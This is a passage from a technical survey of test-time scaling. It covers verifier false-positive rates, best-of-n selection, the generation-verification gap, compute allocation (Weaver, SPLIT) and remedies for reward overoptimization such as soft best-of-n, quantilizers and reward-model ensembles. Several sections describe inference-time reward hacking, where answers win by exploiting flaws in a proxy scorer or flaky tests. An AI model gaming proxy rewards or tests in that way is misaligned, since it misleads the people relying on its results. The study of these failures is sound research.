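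"Wrong" is broader here than in the programming experiments because the judge models are also told to fail answers that reach the right result through unsound reasoning. Since the verifier had already matched the final answers to a reference, faulty reasoning probably accounts for many of the false positives. Others can come from incomplete references, such as one that gave only one of the two values the problem asked for. The broader standard is appropriate for training data or written explanations, but an operator who needs only the final number would count fewer false positives.

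Rao and colleagues explain the trend by the verifier's acceptance rate on each problem. If s = 1, the wrong share of accepted answers is

f(1 − A) / (A(1 − f)),

where A is again the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. With f = 0.05, the wrong share is about 5% if the verifier accepts half of the attempts and 37% if it accepts one in eight. If it accepts only one in twenty, every accepted answer is wrong, because false positives alone would produce that many acceptances.

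An operator who knows f can use this formula to decide when to withhold an answer, without labels for the task. At c = 4, at least 80% of accepted answers must be correct, which requires an acceptance rate of about 21% or more when f = 0.05. In the mixed example, the verifier accepts 81% of attempts on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones, so ten attempts would usually be enough to tell an easy task from a hard one. Resampling stops at the first acceptance, so it never collects this information. The method fails on tasks with poor tests, because a high f also raises the acceptance rate.

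Estimating f requires a reliable audit. In all three groups, the language-model judges found between a quarter and a half as many false positives as the human experts. Only one expert reviewed each answer, so the study couldn't measure how often experts would disagree. But if the experts were right, an operator who relied on either judge to estimate f would overestimate the accuracy ceiling and allow too many attempts.

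## Recognizing a correct answer among many samples

Verifier errors limit the accuracy of the selected answer, but they don't affect coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If each sample for a problem is correct with probability p, coverage on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even when p is 0.01, coverage passes 99% at n = 459. But the user receives only one answer, and its probability of being correct is coverage times the probability of selecting a correct answer when the pool contains one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers the generation-verification gap.

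### A correct answer that loses

Suppose a model answers a word problem ten times and the correct answer is 42. The answers and scores are invented.

| Final answer | Times sampled | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 0.40, 0.48, 0.51, 0.55, 0.62 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.71 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 42 (correct) | 1 | 0.88 |

The scorer ranks the correct answer above eight of the nine wrong ones, but best-of-10 returns 48, the one wrong answer with a higher score. A majority vote picks the most common final answer, regardless of score, and returns 36. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each final answer and also returns 36, which totals 2.56 against 0.88 for the correct answer.

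To be selected, a rare correct answer has to outscore every wrong one in the pool. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and a correct answer outscores a wrong one 95% of the time. A single correct answer would then outscore all 99 wrong answers in a pool of 100 only about 44% of the time.

### Early results on mathematics and code

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that their verifier stopped helping beyond 400 candidates per problem. They got better results from large pools by having several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A single wrong solution with a very high score can win best-of-n but rarely wins such a vote.

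Cobbe and colleagues also found that training a model for accuracy on one attempt can make it a worse source of candidates. As they fine-tuned for more epochs, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but coverage with 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, so they stopped after two epochs. A large model paired with a small verifier did much better than a small model paired with a large verifier. They suggested that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

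Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap on a much larger scale. They drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then selected answers by majority vote, by best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

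Majority voting levels off because rare correct answers don't change which answer is most common. The reward model could in principle have found them, because the reasoning behind them was usually sound. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, the easier school-arithmetic set, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to coverage on the same data. Iyengar notes that the model solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

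When tests or proof checkers can identify correct answers, higher coverage directly improves results. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, so an operator would need equally good tests for choosing a patch to match it.

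Brown and colleagues also report that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had flaky test suites, which can pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. Some generated patches relied on the order of items in a Python set, which has no fixed order, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that at least one wrong patch will pass by chance. If each wrong patch has a one in ten chance of passing, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 will pass. Removing the affected issues left the overall results similar.

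The second problem was that some correct programs fail the tests. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In others, automatically altered test inputs broke the problem's rules, such as by including a zero where the description specifies a positive number. On such problems, a correct program passes only if it also happens to give the expected output.

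### The trade-off between true and false acceptances

A verifier that gives numerical scores has different error rates depending on the threshold score for accepting an answer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the verifier's true-positive rate s against its false-positive rate f at each threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a single problem, this curve and the probability p that a sampled answer is correct fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n.

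Let s(f) be the curve. A wrong answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. If a share f of wrong answers scores higher than this one, a fresh draw scores lower with probability 1 − p·s(f) − (1 − p)f. Among wrong answers, f is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ [1 − p·s(f) − (1 − p)f]ⁿ⁻¹ df.

At n = 2, the scores affect accuracy only through the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. If p is the probability that a single sample is correct, the accuracy of best-of-2 is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. At large n, accuracy depends on the slope g of the curve at its origin, where only the highest scores pass the threshold. Accuracy approaches pg/(pg + 1 − p), which is the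 ceiling formula applied to the strictest threshold.

Suppose p = 0.2. A strict check passes 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a lenient check passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.775. Every answer that passes the strict check also passes the lenient one. A combined scorer gives 2 points to answers that pass both checks, 1 point to those that pass only the lenient check, and 0 to the rest.

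| n | Coverage | Strict check | Lenient check | Combined scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 71.0% | 37.3% | 71.6% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 37.3% | 75.0% |

The strict and lenient checks are equally accurate at n = 2, but the strict check is twice as accurate at large n. Adding the lenient check to the strict one helps at small n but makes no difference as n approaches infinity.

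A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence about performance at large n. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 over 105,840 samples and concludes that its verifier's scores are a stable signal for ranking and selection. By itself, that figure determines performance only for best-of-2. Computing AUROC across many problems can also overstate how well a scorer compares answers to the same problem, because answers to easy problems tend to score higher. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 across issues but only 0.75 within them.

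Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy at small n cannot predict its limit as n grows. For any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, they construct two others with almost the same accuracy up to any chosen n, after which one approaches 0% and the other 100%. Real verifiers showed the same problem. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers had nearly identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well at small n but diverged at larger n. The formula's predictions for single questions closely matched the measured accuracies, which is good evidence for the formula. But both came from the same 1,000 stored answers per question, so the match doesn't test how well the formula forecasts results on new answers.

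If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, the ROC curve is concave, and the accuracy of best-of-n never falls as n grows. So if the decline in accuracy beyond 400 candidates in the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues was more than noise, the highest scores on some problems were less reliable than slightly lower ones.

If the curve is concave, resampling until an answer reaches a threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. In the example, resampling with the strict check takes 6.25 draws on average and is correct 75% of the time, compared with 52% for best-of-6. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows, so this advantage eventually disappears. Resampling is also harder to run in parallel, and the number of draws varies from problem to problem.

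### Verifiers that reason before judging

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained language models to give their verdict as text instead of a number, which lets them reason through a solution first. Users can also sample several verdicts on the same solution and take the majority. With these verifiers, best-of-n accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH in tests of generalization from easier to harder problems. More than half of the selected MATH answers were still wrong, but this figure doesn't show how many of those problems had a correct answer among their samples.

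Later designs get more information from each judge. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), the verifier writes several independent critiques of each solution, and the solution's score is the share of critiques in which the verifier judges it correct. These scores weight a vote on the final answer. The system can decline to answer if the solutions that reach the winning answer have an average score below a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that verifiers improve with finer score scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria, and that these changes improve best-of-n on long tasks. Finer scores can help partly by breaking ties at the top of the range. If the better answers among those tied get higher scores, the ROC curve becomes steeper at its origin.

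Reasoning verifiers still accept many wrong answers from strong models. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a weak and a strong verifier both rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's wrong answers on natural-language reasoning tasks, and the weak verifier rejected more of them than the strong one. When the fraction of wrong answers accepted, f, is above 0.5, acceptance less than doubles an answer's odds of being correct. In the same study, strong verifiers had little advantage over weak ones on very easy problems, very hard problems, and answers from strong models. Neither verifier improved results much in those cases.

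Reasoning also makes each check use more compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* concludes that verifiers that output only a score are more practical at realistic compute budgets. In a summary of that work, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues report that such verifiers, combined with majority voting, match or beat reasoning verifiers for the same compute. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), a score-weighted vote with eight or more samples beat both best-of-n and a plain majority vote on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. This is consistent with the levelling-off that Brown and colleagues saw, since a method can be the best available and still miss rare correct answers.

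### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. A simple average of their scores works poorly because some verifiers are much worse than others. Weights learned from plenty of labelled answers raised accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points over a simple average, but few operators have that many labels. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

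1. Convert every score to accept or reject, and drop verifiers of very low quality.
2. Estimate p, the share of answers that are correct, from labels on about 1% of the data.
3. Measure how often each verifier accepts an answer and how often each pair accepts the same answer. If two verifiers make independent errors, they both accept an answer with probability p·s₁s₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂. Find the values of s and f for all verifiers that best fit these measurements.
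4. Compute the probability that each answer is correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by that verifier's s/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). Return the answer with the highest probability.

The third step relies on the checks being independent, and that assumption can be badly wrong. If the strict and lenient checks were independent, an answer that both accepted would be correct with probability 88%. But if the lenient check accepts everything the strict check accepts, the probability remains 75%.

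Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
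| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The remaining gap averages 4.2 points and is largest on GPQA Diamond, at 8.9 points. Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics set on which few sampled answers were correct.

An outside check by Iyengar casts doubt on the GPQA result. Selecting the answer with the highest released Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, but only about 43% on 646 GPQA tasks, where a single call to a randomly chosen judge gave 46 to 49%. The question sets differ, so this is not a direct replication. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate versions of Weaver to groups of questions sorted by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, which an operator would not know for new questions. Operators should test Weaver on labelled questions from the intended task before using it.

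Running all the verifiers also takes a lot of compute. For 100 answers to one question, the total is 35.35 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the total to 1.01 exaFLOPs. Nearly all of that is probably used to generate the answers, since the small verifier adds only 0.57% to the compute for generation.

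### More answers or more checks

With a fixed budget, every additional check leaves less for generating answers. Iyengar's October 2026 paper presents SPLIT, a method for choosing between more checks and more answers. If generating an answer uses one unit of the budget and each judge call uses c units, a budget of B units allows B/(1 + kc) answers with k calls each. More answers make it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, and more calls per answer can raise the accuracy ceiling.

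Repeated verifier calls on the same answer tend to repeat the same mistake. SPLIT gives each answer its own probability q of being accepted on any one call. Given q, the calls are independent, and a majority of k calls decides whether the answer is accepted. Averaging the probability of majority acceptance over correct answers gives s, and averaging it over wrong answers gives f. If a wrong answer has q = 0.8, more calls make the majority more likely to accept it.

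As an example of allocating a budget, suppose p = 0.2 and each answer and each judge call uses one unit. Every correct answer has q = 0.8. Of the wrong answers, 80% have q = 0.2, and the other 20% are deceptive, with q = 0.8. The operator returns a random accepted answer, and returning none counts as a failure. The numbers in brackets show how many answers each budget allows.

| Calls per answer | Ceiling | Budget of 12 | Budget of 24 | Budget of 60 |
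|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 36.9% (6) | 38.4% (12) | 38.5% (30) |
| 3 | 46.1% | 35.6% (3) | 43.7% (6) | 46.0% (15) |
| 5 | 50.1% | 30.6% (2) | 42.5% (4) | 49.6% (10) |
| 9 | 53.7% | 19.6% (1) | 32.1% (2) | 50.1% (6) |

The best number of calls in the table is one for a budget of 12, three for 24 and nine for 60. At the largest budget, nine calls beat five by only half a percentage point. An operator who assumed the calls were independent would expect 58% accuracy from nine calls at that budget instead of 50%. With unlimited calls and answers, the same operator would expect 100%, but the deceptive answers would still limit accuracy to 56%.

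Verification can lower the success rate when there is only one answer to check. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a language-model verifier reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

To apply SPLIT, an operator first labels a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per task. The method uses the pilot to estimate p and the acceptance probabilities, predicts accuracy for each possible allocation, and picks the best. Iyengar fitted it on half the tasks and tested it on the other half, using eight language-model judges and budgets from 16 to 1,024 units. The table shows how many percentage points each rule fell short of the best allocation in hindsight.

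| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent calls | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Always one call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On MATH-500, one call was almost always enough. For the same number of answers, using nine calls instead of one changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, even before accounting for the extra compute. On GPQA, nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

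The version of SPLIT in the first row keeps each pilot task's answers and judge verdicts together. The judges' accuracy depends on how hard the task is, so averaging their error rates over all tasks instead would have predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 answers, about twice the actual gain.

SPLIT only has to rank allocations correctly, so errors that affect all of them equally don't change the ranking. Its forecasts of actual accuracy are less reliable. For top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the pilot results. The tests also assumed that new tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that a judge call costs as much as an answer. An operator with cheaper judges or a different mix of tasks would need a new plan.

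## Ways to reduce overoptimization

An operator can reduce overoptimization by changing the selection rule or the scorer. The selection rules below still use the proxy reward, but they don't always return the top-scoring answer. Changes to the scorer make a wrong answer less likely to get the top score. Either change is worth making only if it works better than a simpler remedy, plain best-of-n with n chosen from labelled data.

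A new selection rule can help only if true quality declines as the score rises somewhere near the top of the score range. Otherwise the top-scoring answer is the best choice in every batch.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n makes the choice within a batch random:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight e^(λ × score).
3. Return one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

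With λ = 0, every sampled answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the output follows the reference policy. As λ grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the rule, divides the score by λ instead of multiplying by it, so a larger λ there makes selection weaker.

As n grows with λ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy, which uses the same exponential weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. With 64 answers, this bound is at most 0.1 nats for λ up to about 3.3. Doubling λ to 6.6 raises the number of answers needed for the same bound to about 1,800.

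Once soft best-of-n is close to the tilted policy, more answers barely change the output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* shows that for scores between 0 and R, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log[ n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λR)) ],

which never exceeds λR, however large n is. But the tilted policy is optimal only for the proxy reward, so neither result guarantees true quality.

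The same study tested the rule on answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model to judge true quality. When a weak reward model selected the answers, quality fell at large n, but smoothing reduced the fall.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* measured the effect on 60,000 answers to one prompt. The researchers set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except in the top part of the score range, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When that part was the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both methods used the same n in this comparison, but an operator with the labels needed to tune λ could also have used them to choose a smaller n.

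A second experiment used trained proxies with 44 million parameters and a separate gold model. When plain best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward without declining at large n. For proxies that disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs plain best-of-n with the result as n. Averaging the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the random n gives the density of the winner's rank u:

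(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)).

With μ = 3, best-of-Poisson uses four draws on average and has a win rate of 77.2% at 0.49 nats. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 80% at 0.64 nats. Best-of-Poisson is very close to the tilted policy when scores are ranks, but plain best-of-n is already nearly optimal on that scale, so any gain would be small.

The rule's advantage is that μ can take any positive value. With μ = 0.5, the win rate is 57.4%, between the 50% of a single draw and the 66.7% of best-of-2. This is useful if the reward model is too weak to justify even best-of-2. The rule doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, since it can make an answer up to μ + 1 times as likely. In the experiments, the true reward also rose and then fell as μ grew.

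HedgeTune, from the same paper, sets n, λ or μ from answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, then finds the parameter value at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true reward. For plain best-of-n this condition is

∫₀¹ (true reward at rank u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

For soft best-of-n with a fixed n, rank and true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers at the best selection strength. A positive covariance means that shifting more weight to high ranks still helps, while a negative one means that selection is already too strong.

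The paper justifies this search with a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as the parameter changes. It states the theorem for any bounded true reward, but the theorem is false for some of them. For example, if answers are correct only when their rank lies between 0.5 and 0.95 or above 0.998, the accuracy of best-of-n is 76% at n = 4, 16% at n = 64 and 98% at n = 2,000, so it has two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-n if true reward rises with rank up to some point and then falls. An operator should therefore plot the whole curve from the stored pool before relying on a single solution.

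### The chi-squared rule

Huang, Block and colleagues designed their rule to maximize expected true reward when the reward model has a small mean squared error. The rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence from the expected proxy reward. This divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, where w is the density ratio between the new policy and the reference policy. Squaring makes the penalty rise steeply for large density ratios. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 31.3, and the chi-squared divergence grows roughly in proportion to n.

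If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, setting the derivative to zero gives the best density ratio:

w = max(0, (score − cutoff)/β).

The cutoff is the value that makes w average 1 over the reference policy. Answers below the cutoff get no weight. Above it, the weight rises linearly, which is slower than the exponential weights of the tilted policy. A smaller β raises the cutoff and strengthens selection. To sample from this policy, an operator must estimate the cutoff from a batch of scores, then accept or reject answers with probabilities that match the weights.

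The rule's guarantee does not weaken as the batch grows, but Sriraman and Block point out that tuned plain best-of-n mostly beat it in practice. They also prove that for win rate, the rule can be worse than their own by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β.

### The top-quantile rule

Sriraman and Block penalize a policy only where its density ratio exceeds a cap M. The best policy under their penalty is a random draw from the answers whose proxy scores are in the top 1/M of the reference policy's distribution. An operator can approximate it as follows:

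1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Keep the N/M highest-scoring answers, rounding N/M up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of these at random.

If N = M, the rule is plain best-of-M. As N grows, the proxy win rate approaches 1 − 1/(2M) and the KL divergence approaches log M. In this limit, the rule with M = 32.5 has the same 98.5% win rate as best-of-64, but its KL divergence is slightly higher, at 3.48 nats compared with 3.17. However, it multiplies any answer's probability by at most 32.5, while best-of-64 can multiply a rare answer's probability by nearly 64.

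The bound on its true win rate has the same two main terms as the bound for best-of-n, with M in place of n, plus a term of 1/N. So drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the operator measures win rate against a policy other than the reference policy, the 1/N term becomes √(M/N), and N may have to be many times M to keep this term small.

More samples can still reduce quality despite the guarantee. In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand contains an invented citation and gets a top score. Plain best-of-1,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time. The top-quantile rule with M = 1,000 returns one 73% of the time at N = 2,000 and almost always at very large N, because the top thousandth of the distribution consists entirely of flawed answers. With M = 100, the share of flawed answers can't exceed 10%, and the average true reward approaches 2.43, compared with at most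 2.28 for plain best-of-n. The top-quantile rule can therefore beat plain best-of-n at any n, but it needs many more samples and can do worse if M is badly chosen.

Jessica Taylor described the same selection rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. She proposed it to limit the harm from a utility function that omits something important. The rule makes no answer more than M times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the expected amount of any harm also increases by at most a factor of M. This holds even if nobody has defined the harm or can measure it. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, M = 10 keeps the rate at or below one in 1,000.

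Best-of-10 gives the same limit on harm, with a proxy win rate of 90.9%. The top-quantile rule with M = 10 approaches 95%, but only when N is large. Sriraman and Block report no experiments with their rule, so its advantage on real reward models remains untested.

### One batch under each rule

The ten answers below are invented, and the first has a spurious top score. The other columns give each answer's chance of selection. Soft best-of-n uses λ = 1, the chi-squared rule uses β = 0.6 (which puts the cutoff at 0.9), and the top-quantile rule uses M = 2.5, so it picks from the top four.

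| Proxy score | True score | Plain | Soft | Chi-squared | Top-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 100% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 16.2% | 21.7% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 13.3% | 18.3% | 25% |
| 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.8% | 13.3% | 25% |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 7.3% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
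| 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the expected true score of the returned answer. The last column shows what this would be if the top score were genuine and the top-scoring answer had a true score of 1.0.

| Rule | Spurious top score | Genuine top score |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Plain best-of-10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Soft, λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
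| Soft, λ = 3 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Top-quantile, M = 5 (top two) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Top-quantile, M = 2.5 (top four) | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Soft best-of-n with λ = 1 does worse than a random pick when the top score is spurious. It selects the bad top-scoring answer only 36% of the time, but often returns a poor answer from lower in the list. The chi-squared rule selects the top-scoring answer about as often but gives no weight to the four lowest-scoring answers.

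The best rule depends on how often top scores are spurious. If every batch looked like one of these two cases, plain best-of-10 would be best when fewer than 11% of top scores were spurious, picking from the top two would be best between 11% and 33%, and picking from the top four would be best above 33%. Finding out which range applies requires true labels on top-scoring answers. Soft best-of-n and the chi-squared rule are never best with the settings shown, though another list could favour them.

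Soft best-of-n is sensitive to the size of the spurious score. If that score were 6.0 instead of 3.0, soft best-of-n with λ = 1 would return that answer 92% of the time, and the expected true score would fall to 0.15. The top-quantile rule would give the same result because it uses only the order of the scores. Applying the exponential weights to ranks instead of raw scores, as HedgeTune does, also removes this sensitivity. An operator who uses raw scores has to retune λ for every reward model, since each has its own scale.

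### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways to combine them:

- the mean of the members' scores;
- the score of the worst member, meaning the lowest score that any member gives;
- the mean minus λ times the variance between members, which penalizes disagreement.

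Suppose three members score the spurious answer from the batch 6.0, 2.0 and 1.0, and score the second answer 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0. The means are 3.0 and 2.2, so the mean still selects the spurious answer. The worst-member scores are 1.0 and 2.0, and the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 gives 0.67 and 2.19, so both of these methods select the second answer. But if all three members had scored the spurious answer close to 3.0, every method would have selected it.

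Using the lowest score makes sense only if the members share a scale. Comparison data don't fix the zero point of a reward model, so one member could score every answer five points lower than the others. The ensemble would then use that member's scores alone. Subtracting each member's average score on the same prompt from its scores avoids this.

The experiment followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, but had different random seeds for the new output layer and the data order. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

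For proxies with 44 million parameters, all three ensemble methods raised the gold reward at n = 12,500 by about 30% with exact labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the worst-member score or the disagreement penalty led to no overoptimization up to that n (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles also helped with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the reference policy, so they can add to the benefit of a larger reward model.

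The percentages compare ensembles with the average single reward model at n = 12,500, where a single model may be well past its peak. Part of the gain therefore comes from avoiding a decline that a smaller n would also have avoided. An ensemble that keeps improving would still help an operator who can't measure where the peak is. Most reasonable values of the disagreement penalty worked well, and the worst-member score has no parameter to tune.

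In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both reinforcement learning and reranking. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But even these ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization, because all members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

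The two studies are compatible. Reversing labels at random can cause different errors in members trained with different seeds, so comparing the members exposes many of those errors. A systematic bias in the training comparisons, such as a preference for long answers, pushes every member in the same direction. The ensembles in the first study also varied only the fine-tuning seeds, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker option. An operator should therefore check whether an ensemble's top-scoring answers share a flaw before trusting its members' agreement.

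Scoring with five models also takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute. One uses a shared network with several output layers. Another gives each member its own small set of additional weights (LoRA). One comparison found this more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Averaging improves reliability on unfamiliar answers, but it leaves no separate scores for measuring disagreement.

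### Weighted pools of language models

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, learn how much to trust each scorer. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. The scorers can be reward models, or language models that score an answer by its probability. If model 1 generated the candidates, the combined score is

ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … − s₁,

where sᵢ is the answer's score from model i and ωᵢ is that model's weight. The last term corrects for the fact that sampling from model 1 already favours answers it considers probable. The operator can use the combined score for soft selection or simply return the highest-scoring answer. A negative weight treats a model's approval as evidence against an answer.

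The experiment used four small language models on GSM8K. Each model in turn generated up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored those answers by average log-probability per token. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 labelled problems and tested them on another 1,119. The table gives accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200. The best-of-n column uses the best-performing scorer, either a single model or an unweighted sum of models.

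| Model that generated the answers | One answer | Best-of-n | Weighted pool, top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The pool gained 1.4 to 3.4 points over the best unweighted scorer for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. For Gemma's answers, the pool gave Phi a weight of 33.9 and the next-highest scorer 10.2, so it relied mainly on its strongest member. A single answer from Phi was more accurate than the pool's choice among up to 200 answers from any of the weaker models. An operator who can run Phi as a scorer should therefore first consider sampling answers from it.

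Wang and colleagues also show why shared errors limit a pool. Suppose m equally good models each judge a correct answer against a wrong one, and the correct answer's advantage has mean 1, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of η between models. With the best weights, the pool picks the correct answer with probability

Φ( √( m / (1 + η(m − 1)) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

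| Correlation η | One model | Four models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 86.1% | 86.8% |

At a correlation of 0.8, four models provide most of the possible gain. This fits the earlier finding that reward model ensembles improved little beyond four or five members. Replacing a member with one that makes different errors would help more than adding another similar one.

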